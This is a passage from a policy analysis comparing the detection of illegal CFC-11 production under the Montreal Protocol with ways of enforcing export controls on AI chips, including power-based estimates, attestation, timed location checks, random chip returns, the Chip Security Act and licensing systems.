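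A map that locates emissions by province can't identify the factories responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency began visiting Chinese foam companies soon after the 2018 paper appeared and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The group's *Montreal Protocol Must Adapt Fast to Crack Down on Illegal Ozone-Killer CFCs* reported that laboratories then confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated. One company said it used the gas in 90% to 95% of its production. The group chose which companies to approach, as it had in its earlier undercover work, so the samples don't show how common the practice was.

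Chinese officials found much less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, report that the 2018 enforcement campaign covered 1,172 companies making a foam ingredient and found ten small operations that had used some CFC-11. Officials seized 29.9 tonnes of the illegal gas, about 0.4% of the estimated yearly rise in emissions from eastern China. Production was probably larger than the rise, because foam traps much of the gas. Some producers may have stopped or hidden their stock before the inspectors came. Without the air measurements, the inspection results would have suggested that the problem was very small.

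### The fall, and a dispute about old foam

Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues, drawing on two studies from February 2021, report that emissions from eastern China fell by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from 2014–2017 to 2019.

The timing suggests that publicity and Chinese enforcement worked, but they may have ended a trade that was already shrinking before the 2018 discovery. Factories that make CFC-11 usually make some CFC-12 too, and they use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material. Emissions of CFC-12 from eastern China dropped suddenly around 2016 and those of carbon tetrachloride around 2017, before the first paper came out.

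Liu and colleagues dispute the scale of the illegal production. They argue that earlier models of old foam did not adequately account for how long buildings and refrigerators last and what happens when people scrap them. Their model assumes no illegal production and gives global emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018 (range 26,000–56,000). In the model, China's emissions rise from 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year, which would account for almost half of the increase measured in the east of the country.

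This is a reasonable objection to the size of the estimates, but old foam doesn't explain the sudden fall well. In the model, China's emissions fall only from 11,000 tonnes in 2017 to 10,000 in 2019, far less than the drop measured from Gosan and Hateruma. Even the top of the model's range for global emissions is below the measured average of 69,000 tonnes. Liu and colleagues accept that some illegal production took place, and their middle scenario assumes 25,000 tonnes a year.

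### Limits of the air measurements

The rise began in 2013 and became public in 2018, because scientists needed several years of data to separate it from changes in the weather. By the end of 2019, the unexpected emissions had reached between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The delay did limited damage because the emissions then stopped. According to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023), a United Nations assessment concluded that they had probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by a year. Scientists had feared a delay of up to a decade if the emissions continued. A five-year wait would do more harm with chips, since much of a smuggled server's useful life would be over.

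The measurements also revealed a different offence from smuggling, in which factories made and used a gas that nobody was allowed to make. When a smuggler in the 1990s took lawfully made CFC-12 from China to Florida, the gas leaked out in Florida instead of somewhere else, and the world total stayed about the same. Regional stations could in principle have detected the extra American emissions, but old refrigerators and cars were leaking large amounts of the same gas. Small traders would have escaped notice in any case. Taifun's 650 tonnes over three years were far below the 5,000-tonne margin of error on the yearly rise in CFC-11.

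High emissions may also come from factories that are breaking no rule. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after governments banned most uses. But factories are still allowed to use the chemical as a raw material, and some of it escapes. Countries long assumed that about 0.5% of such raw materials leaked out. An April 2026 study puts the figure at about 3.6%, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

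The method has continued to produce useful checks. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 6,814 new measurements from 2024 and estimated that China's emissions of CFC-12, which smugglers once favoured, had fallen by 72% since 2016. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, but still did not match what governments had promised.

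### What a data centre reveals

A working AI chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and much of the power and cooling equipment at a large data centre is visible from above. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection today and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

The next step is to turn power into a number of chips:

number of chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for cooling)

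A site drawing 20 megawatts (MW) would hold between 7,400 and 14,000 recent Nvidia chips, assuming that each chip, with its share of the server, draws roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kW and that cooling and other equipment add roughly 10% to 50%. The range is almost a factor of two even if the power figure is exact, and estimating power from satellite images would add more error. Some servers may also be idle or still in boxes.

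The same assumptions give these figures for cases described earlier:

| Chips | Number | Power if all are running |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese university purchases found by C4ADS | 56 | 0.08 to 0.15 MW |
| Servers ordered in the Taiwanese case | 1,040 | 1.5 to 2.8 MW |
| Megaspeed, processors Nvidia catalogued | 86,000 | 120 to 230 MW |
| Megaspeed, processors imported | 136,000 | 190 to 370 MW |

In the Taiwanese case, the grid operator's records might have shown without an inspection that the site had too little power, since a connection of a few hundred kilowatts could not have run 130 servers.

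Megaspeed is harder to check this way. If all its sites together drew 210 MW, the reading would fit both Nvidia's count and the full number of imports. Investigators could narrow the ranges by finding out which chip models the company had and how efficient its cooling was, but they would still need the addresses of all the sites.

Power use is also weak evidence of what the computers are doing. Ansari points out that climate models, molecular simulations and financial calculations can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

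Software does better with data from inside a computing centre. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, using measures such as network traffic and memory use, but only where the operator cooperated. Even at that accuracy, a wide search might produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 computing centres were training AI models, and the software classified 95% of each group correctly, it would flag about 48 of the 50 and about 48 others that were doing something else.

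Correctly identifying a data centre from a distance would not reveal whether its chips were smuggled. A data centre full of Huawei chips could look much the same from above as one full of Nvidia chips, and a licensed H200 uses the same power as a smuggled one. An image of a building in Johor would not show whether the customer was in Malaysia or China. Investigators need to see the chips or use technical tests such as location verification to learn which ones are inside, and they need sales records to learn how the owner got them.

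### Small and scattered sites

A smuggler's customers can also spread their chips out. The 56 chips in the university contracts went to several institutions and would draw no more than about 150 kW in total, so no satellite would pick them out on a campus. A training run on this scale can still matter. Ansari reports that BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, which is also an average of 150 kW.

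Larger quantities could disappear in the same way. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors were running in one place, they would need roughly 70 to 135 MW, enough to attract attention. Divided among 50 existing data centres, they would add only 1.4 to 2.7 MW to each.

Chips scattered across different cities can't exchange data as quickly as chips in the same building. This matters for training the largest models, but much less for answering users' questions with a finished model, which many small groups of chips can do separately. Remote detection is therefore likely to work best against the biggest training sites and worst against the ordinary commercial use that may absorb many smuggled chips.

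### Checking a national total

South Korean and Japanese stations could measure China's CFC-11 emissions without China's permission. Satellites can similarly observe individual data centres without permission from the country being checked. Electricity records don't provide an independent check, because that country controls them.

China's total electricity use would not reveal much about smuggled chips, even if the figures were perfect. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. These would need about 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts if all of them were H100s, and probably less in practice because newer chips do more work per watt. That comes to 8 to 11 billion kWh a year, or about 0.1% of the roughly 10 trillion kWh China uses, which is far too little to stand out from the changes in demand caused by weather or factory output.

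Another approach would be to subtract the chips found in lawful data centres from the total manufactured. This has the same form as the CFC-11 balance, but the errors would be too large. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, a 7% error in counting the lawful ones could add 700,000 chips to the smuggling estimate or hide that many, which is more than Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled into China. The lawful count would also depend on declarations by the companies that own the chips, while the CFC-11 stations measured the gas whether or not anyone had declared it.

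## Tests that identify and locate the goods

Air samples and satellite images can point to a region or a building, but a case against a particular trader needs evidence about particular goods. For refrigerants, testing the gas could show which chemical was in a cylinder, but not which sale it came from. A test of a recent AI chip can identify the individual chip and set a limit on how far away it is, provided that the chip is running and connected to a network.

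### What is in the cylinder

A cylinder's label is weak evidence of its contents, because a smuggler can print any label and CFC-12 looks the same as its substitutes. A pressure gauge could expose CFC-12 labelled as HCFC-22, because in a sealed cylinder at 20 °C, CFC-12 has a pressure of about 5.7 bar and HCFC-22 about 9 bar. HFC-134a was a better disguise because its pressure is also about 5.7 bar.

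Portable refrigerant identifiers can tell all three apart. An officer feeds a little gas into the instrument, which shines infrared light through the sample. Each refrigerant absorbs a different pattern of wavelengths, so within a few minutes the officer knows which gas it is, or roughly what a mixture contains. This is enough to detect CFC-12 labelled as HFC-134a, which Philippine officials found in 2003. The result applies only to the cylinder tested, which may not be typical of the others in the container.

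An identifier can't tell new CFC-12 from recycled, so a laboratory has to look for traces of use, such as compressor oil, moisture, acids and other refrigerants. The absence of these traces exposed Taifun. But careful reprocessing can make old gas almost as clean as new, and Ningbo Sino-Resource was willing to make new gas dirtier. A purity test is therefore better at raising doubts about a certificate than at settling them.

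Bans on disposable cylinders let officers act without testing the contents. The European Union banned disposable cylinders for HFC refrigerants in 2007, which gave officers grounds to stop any they found. Disposable cylinders also suit smugglers because they can be sold over the counter, while refillable ones have to go back to a depot, which usually means keeping track of customers. A US federal appeals court struck down a similar Environmental Protection Agency ban for HFCs in 2023 because Congress had not given the agency that power.

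Refillable cylinders often have a number stamped into the metal, but it identifies only the cylinder, which anyone can refill with something else. Once two lots of CFC-12 have mixed, no test can tell them apart or trace either to its first buyer.

### From the label to the chip

Data centre inspectors usually read a chip's serial number from a label, but anyone can put a label on another machine, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with dummy machines. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could strip the identifier from one chip and attach it to another.

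Attestation doesn't depend on labels. NVIDIA describes how it works in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large groups of chips:

1. A program on the server asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The chip signs the measurements with credentials stored on it, which trace back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia over a secure connection.
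4. Nvidia's system compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

The attestation check runs daily or on demand. Neither a sticker nor an empty case can produce the signature. Attestation takes more time and requires the chip to be switched on, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first screen chips by serial number and then confirm the numbers by attestation.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This excludes the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 models that Hsu admitted smuggling. The obstacle may be Nvidia's service rather than the hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already used the H100's ability to prove its identity in demonstrations.

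Attestation also depends on how well the key is protected. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that commercial chip makers don't usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A Chinese buyer with a smuggled server is in that position, so CNAS wants governments and companies to pay for stronger defences.

### Timing a reply

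Attestation shows which chip is replying, and the time the reply takes can show roughly where it is. In delay-based location verification, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

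A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one could mean a distant chip or a busy network, so the tester needs to repeat the measurement and use the fastest result.

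How well response times can locate a chip depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 20 milliseconds. A chip in neighbouring Johor should easily reply faster than that. For a server in Bangkok, a little over 800 km from the nearest part of China, the threshold falls to about 8 milliseconds. In Hanoi, less than 150 km from the border, it is about 1.5 milliseconds, so ordinary network delays could make a lawful chip in the city look as if it might be in China.

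*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald call the version that researchers have built for H100 chips "rudimentary", but it shows that a chip already on the market can take part in the test without new hardware. A demonstration with willing operators is weak evidence of how the test would perform across thousands of data centres, some of whose owners would want it to fail.

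A capable owner could distort the timing, or an attacker could take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central registry of where each chip should be.

Published cost estimates are low but inconsistent. IAPS says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same research, give a similar figure for developing the firmware alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The higher estimate is safer for planning. For 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. By comparison, Chinese universities paid about $30,000 per chip in the contracts C4ADS found.

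Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of timed replies and physical inspections. They found timed replies more cost-effective but concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections. Combining the two makes sense because a server can test thousands of machines that inspectors don't have time to visit, while inspectors can check machines that are switched off.

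### Before the chip is switched on

Timed replies can't locate a chip in a lorry or warehouse, because someone must first install it and connect it to a network. This is a serious gap. If the Super Micro servers went on to China without ever running in Southeast Asia, a landmark server there would never have received a reply from them.

A deadline would make missing replies a warning sign. BIS could, for example, require every exported chip to send a first reply within 60 days of delivery, and send an inspector if too many missed the deadline. Some honest buyers would miss it, since chips can sit in boxes for months while a data centre is being built, but an inspector could quickly confirm this by counting the boxes and testing a few chips.

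Repeated checks would be more useful against smugglers who install the chips before moving them on. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. A single visit would have found nothing wrong, but a daily check could have revealed that the machines had gone offline, perhaps while they were still in transit.

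Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Johor that a Chinese company rents would pass every test.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking where chips are, all of which they think the United States could put into practice in about a year:

| Method | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers |
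| Visiting the site | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | Staged or artificial video |
| Directing staff who carry a camera | Medium | Staged or artificial video |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Needs a registry and secure places to receive chips |
| Timing replies | High | No information before installation |

The ratings are judgements, since export enforcers don't yet use random returns or timed replies.

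On a site visit, inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records, check that the equipment works and look for signs that someone has changed the labels. They would also check the identity of the people showing them round. One of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

BIS's records are a weakness because they don't show how many chips should be in a building today. Its licence applications and export filings show only the total sent to a buyer. Its general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs. Only data centres in a special programme for approved buyers must keep them and report twice a year. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips at any other site may not know whether there should be 5,000 or 8,000.

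Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than travelling there, but a video inspection is easier to fake. AI software can now generate convincing live video of a data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to control the encrypted video link and ask staff to do things they can't predict, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each fixed camera would be in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other.

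Nuclear inspectors have used remote cameras for years. But in the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on checking individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A chip buyer could likewise comply with the rules at one data centre and send its other chips elsewhere.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

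Removing chips would probably not be a great burden, because data centres already replace faulty ones. Staff at one American computing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend owners replacements while it had their chips.

### How many chips to ask for

A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share f of a buyer's chips is missing and BIS asks for n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

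1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of a fleet's chips are missing, 60 requests for randomly chosen chips have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 60 requests work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000.

The number of requests BIS needs depends on the share of chips missing. If only 1% are missing, 60 requests have a 45% chance of including one, and BIS would need about 300 to reach 95%. But if the 37% of Megaspeed's processors that Nvidia did not catalogue had left, seven requests would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A very small trial of this method could therefore have helped settle a question that remained open after visits by Nvidia and US officials.

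The calculation assumes that a diverted chip can't come back before the deadline. It also treats every failure to return a chip as evidence of diversion, which would be unfair to owners whose chips had broken. If the registry was a year out of date and owners had thrown away the 0.45% of chips they replaced in that time, an honest owner would have about a 24% chance of failing to return at least one of 60 chips. Owners would need to report replacements promptly, and BIS would need to treat one missing chip as a reason to ask for more chips.

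A single round of requests would also put about $4 million of hardware in the post, if each of the sixty chips is worth an eighth of a $540,000 server. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it and two other chip export measures in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

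The three measures were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include them in the final defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the bill, as they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. A company attestation is a signed statement, not a cryptographic attestation. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion,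 and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The department's choice among these options could matter more than the passage of the law. If the rule accepted signed statements, smugglers would have one more form to falsify, like the allegedly false certificate in the Thai case. If it required timed replies and inspections, smugglers would have to produce a working chip. Either approach should cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects costs of about $12 million over 2026–31, for ten extra staff.

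### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has started to require some tracking without waiting for the law. In December 2025, it announced an optional service, which became Fleet Intelligence, that let data centre operators monitor temperature, power use and faults. The service became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU fleet intelligence platform* (2026).

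On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers can use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery.

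The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement should raise the number, but it applies to only one kind of customer, which would include a company like Megaspeed. It might have missed the buyer in the Super Micro case, which ordered servers as if for its own use, and Lui, who allegedly sent his to freight companies.

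Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* describes a display that shows the machines whose chips they have enrolled. If a customer enrolled 86,000 processors and left out 50,000, the display would not show the omitted ones. Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the display with sales records to notice the gap, which is harder when the customer bought the chips through resellers. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

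It is also unclear how hard it would be to falsify the reported location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a method based on how long replies take to reach its servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's technical introduction to the finished service explains the identity check in detail but doesn't mention timing, and it describes grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them. If auditors have to rely on the customer's entry for that site, they will be trusting the customer they are supposed to check.

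### Objections and replies

The chip industry's first objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

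The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to the H100 prototypes and argues that the industry's demand for proof at global scale before anyone may require the technology is circular. The group is right that the technology has to be deployed widely before it can be tested at that scale. But the prototypes don't show how reliable the technology is, and introducing it gradually would show how often lawful chips fail the test before penalties depend on the result. Since Nvidia now requires customers to use a tracking tool, it can hardly claim that tracking its newest chips is impossible.

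Privacy is a more lasting concern. A data centre's customers may not want an American company or government to know what they are doing with the chips. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave officials a built-in way to read private data, as an example to avoid. CNAS argues that a timed reply can confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location or anything about its use.

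This answer is good for timed replies but weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia data on how heavily customers use their chips, how much power the chips draw and what faults occur. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it collects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the bill would allow periodic inspections instead for operators who refuse any outside connection.

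Nvidia's main security argument concerns remote control. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Location verification requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia says its own program can read data from a chip but can't change its settings. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analyses a draft of the Act that prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

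Without a switch, officials who learned that a chip had reached China could not turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia's objection would be much stronger against that proposal, because a fault in a licensing system could shut down a lawful data centre, whereas a fault in a location check produces a false alarm.

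The remaining objection is commercial. Tracking would add compliance costs, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes, and some foreign customers might prefer chips that no American agency can monitor. Supporters reply that verification could also open markets, since officials have less reason to refuse a sale if they can check where the chips are. The 2025 proposal *Conditional export controls on AI chips* cites a BIS scheme that offered approved data centre companies easier access to chips if they could show that the chips had stayed in the intended country. The scheme explicitly allowed timed replies as proof.

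That exchange works only if the government keeps its side. The measures before Congress in December would add tracking and tighten limits on sales to China at the same time, and BIS had just introduced new licence requirements for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers in those countries would have more reason to accept tracking if it meant a faster licence. For now, neoclouds that want Nvidia's newest chips have few good alternatives, so Nvidia can insist that they use its tool. It will find that harder if Chinese chips become good enough for those customers.

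## Licensing and tracking systems

An inspector who finds 5,000 chips in a data centre needs a record of how many there should be. Licences help create that record because traders have to tell a government what they are shipping and where before the goods leave. The Montreal Protocol did not require licences at first, and many members still did not license exports nine years after agreeing to do so.

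### From yearly totals to licences

The original treaty limited how much of each substance a country could produce and consume. Governments reported yearly totals and chose for themselves how to stay within the limits. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006) explains that neither enforcement agencies nor the treaty's drafters foresaw a black market. Yearly totals did little to stop smuggling, because smugglers had sold the gas long before anyone compared the figures.

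The drafters planned for countries that stayed outside the treaty and kept making CFCs. Article 4 required members to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting these chemicals to non-members in 1993. A non-member was exempt only if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits. The bans gave countries without their own CFC factories a strong reason to join, since most of their suppliers were members. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

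Article 4 did little against smuggling, though, because China, India, Russia and the United States were all members by the time the black market appeared. Trade between members needed a separate rule. Governments added one, Article 4B, through the Montreal Amendment of 1997. It requires each country that ratifies the amendment to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Countries had until January 2000 or three months after the article became binding on them, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait longer before licensing HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide.

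Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol requires licences for used CFCs as well as new ones, which mattered because smugglers had been passing off new CFCs as recycled. But it doesn't require the exporting country to ask the importing country about a shipment, and it doesn't cover goods in transit through a third country. In 2005 the members urged each other to license transit too, "if technically and administratively feasible" (UNEP, *Decision XVII/16*).

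UNEP's *Executive summary of the report on the study of international trade* (2004) reports that experts who reviewed the problem for the members in 2002 thought better use of licences would be the most productive remedy. They rejected a new universal label for new gas because traders could falsify it as easily as existing labels. They preferred a separate licence for each shipment, advance clearance from the importing country, and a comparison of import licences with export licences. They also wanted governments to check whether traders used the licences they received, and to demand proof that "used" gas had been used.

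Progress was slow. Brack and colleagues found in 2006 that many countries still had no export licences and that some left whole categories of substances out of their systems. The ozone offices that issued the licences often communicated badly with the customs officers who saw the goods.

Nobody knew much about how well the systems worked either. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' phase-out of ozone-depleting substances, had evaluated its licensing and customs-training projects by 2005. The members asked the Fund's executive committee to take up the recommendations, especially those on training. But a year later, Brack and colleagues wrote that there had still been very little assessment of whether national licensing was working as intended.

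### One shipment under informal consent

Informal prior informed consent (iPIC) fills part of the gap that Article 4B leaves between two countries' licences. Suppose a Chinese factory wants to sell one container of CFC-12, about 16 tonnes, to a company in Indonesia:

1. The exporter applies to the Chinese authorities for an export licence and names the buyer, the substance and the quantity.
2. Before deciding, the Chinese ozone office sends these details to its Indonesian counterpart.
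3. The Indonesian office checks whether the buyer is a registered importer, whether its import licence is genuine and whether it has enough of its quota left.
4. Indonesia confirms the shipment or objects to it.
5. China grants or refuses the export licence.

The third step exposes forged import licences, because the office that supposedly issued them has no record of them. It also exposes genuine licences that the buyer has already used up, and exporters who have used the name of a company that never ordered any gas.

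This could have helped in some of the cases described earlier. If a supplier's government had asked Nepal about the 368 tonnes for which Nepali traders opened letters of credit in early 2001, it would have learned that the country was about to limit imports to 26 tonnes. The brokers in Operation Cool Breeze said their gas was going to Latin American and Caribbean countries, but they sold it in Florida. Asking those countries might have revealed that nobody there was expecting it.

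Taifun would have escaped licence checks because it declared its CFCs as R-227, which isn't a listed gas and so needs no ozone licence. No ozone office would have asked about it. The same is true of CFC-12 in HFC-134a packaging, which Ningbo Sino-Resource offered in 2005 to avoid the licence system after using up its own licence. Contraband hidden behind legal cylinders would also pass, since both governments would be discussing the legal gas.

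Consent is only as reliable as the office that gives it. The British importer of "recycled" Russian CFCs had a real licence from the European Commission, which would presumably have confirmed it if asked. Nepal had almost no import controls before 2001, so its officials would have had little reason to refuse a shipment. Because iPIC is voluntary, smugglers can also send goods through a country that doesn't take part.

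Refused shipments are an unreliable measure of the smuggling that iPIC prevents, because some refusals correct honest mistakes about quotas and some exporters may send the same gas later under another name.

The workload, at least, is small. Brack and colleagues estimated that the 132 countries that used CFCs in 2004 without making any imported an average of 16 containers each, or about 2,100 a year in total. If each container required one query that took an hour at each end, the queries would have occupied two or three full-time officials in total. Almost 50 of the countries received less than one container a year, so many officers would have had too few queries to gain much experience.

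### The 2006 tracking study

CFC smuggling had gone on for ten years before governments considered more ambitious measures. In early 2005 the secretariat invited proposals from the treaty's more than 180 members and received seven submissions. One suggestion was a formal consent procedure like that of the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste. Others were to track goods in transit and to have governments exchange copies of licences showing the amounts actually shipped. UNEP's *Report of the workshop on illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances* (2005) records that experts from 15 countries met in Montreal that April to discuss the ideas. None came from China or Russia, the two main sources of contraband, or from Singapore, an important transit country.

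The members then set aside up to $200,000 for a feasibility study. Chatham House, a London research institute, wrote it with the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wanted stricter controls. The team interviewed officials or companies in 20 countries and territories, counting the European Union as one, and received completed questionnaires from 11 more. Dubai's ozone office and Nepal's customs service were among those that didn't take part. These are serious gaps, because Dubai re-exported most of the CFCs it imported and Nepal had been a main route into India.

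Brack and colleagues report that members' import and export figures differed by about 5% on average. For CFCs the gap was almost 13%, and in one case the figures differed by 74%. The records of some pairs of trading partners in Asia and the Pacific differed by as much as 2,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. The study estimates illegal trade at 10% to 20% of legal trade, so ordinary discrepancies between records were about as large as the smuggling. Officials could not separate the two by comparing national totals, but they could by comparing individual licences and investigating each shipment that one government had licensed and the other had no record of.

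The team also looked at nine other international systems, including those for endangered species, hazardous waste and rough diamonds. Most used a single type of permit with fairly little bureaucracy, even when they handled many more shipments than the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol was unusual in not always monitoring exports.

The study groups its options into three packages:

| Package | Main measures | What it would require |
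|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Export licences in every country; reports of where all exports go; matching of records shipment by shipment | Mostly existing staff and rules |
| Medium term | A central office to match records; iPIC in high-risk regions; lists of trusted and banned traders | More staff time in large trading countries and at the secretariat |
| Long term | Compulsory consent; licences for transit; a central trade database | New decisions by the members, a treaty amendment and probably new national laws |

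Each package depends on the one before it. An importing country can't reliably confirm a shipment without a working licence system to check it against. This ordering is sensible, but it left no time for the strongest measures. According to the paper, the long-term options were not particularly relevant to CFCs because production was due to end worldwide in 2010.

The low value of the illegal CFC trade may also have discouraged spending on tracking. Brack and colleagues valued the trade at $25 million to $60 million a year. At the price in the Taiwanese case, $60 million would buy only about 110 AI servers. A tracking system that seemed too expensive for refrigerants could cost little relative to the value of the chips it covers.

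In their 2007 decision on the study, XIX/12, the members in effect endorsed much of the first package and made the rest optional. The decision urged countries to carry out the licensing they had already promised, and listed iPIC, shipment-by-shipment permits and transit monitoring as measures they could consider.

### Who needs an American licence

A chip exporter deals mainly with one government. BIS grants the licence, and nobody in the receiving country has to issue a matching one.

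Until November 2026, whether a shipment needed a BIS licence depended on its destination and the buyer's parent company. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists about 45 countries and territories covered by the October 2023 rules, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS reviewed most applications for countries not under an American arms embargo with a presumption of approval, and those for China and other embargoed countries with a presumption of denial.

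BIS restated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies needed a licence wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list. A seller could send servers to a local company there without a licence unless it knew of a forbidden owner or use. Much of the alleged smuggling in the American cases relied on this gap in the rules.

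### The November 2026 rule

The new rule adds those three countries, along with Indonesia and Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), exports and re-exports to any of the five, and transfers within them, now need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

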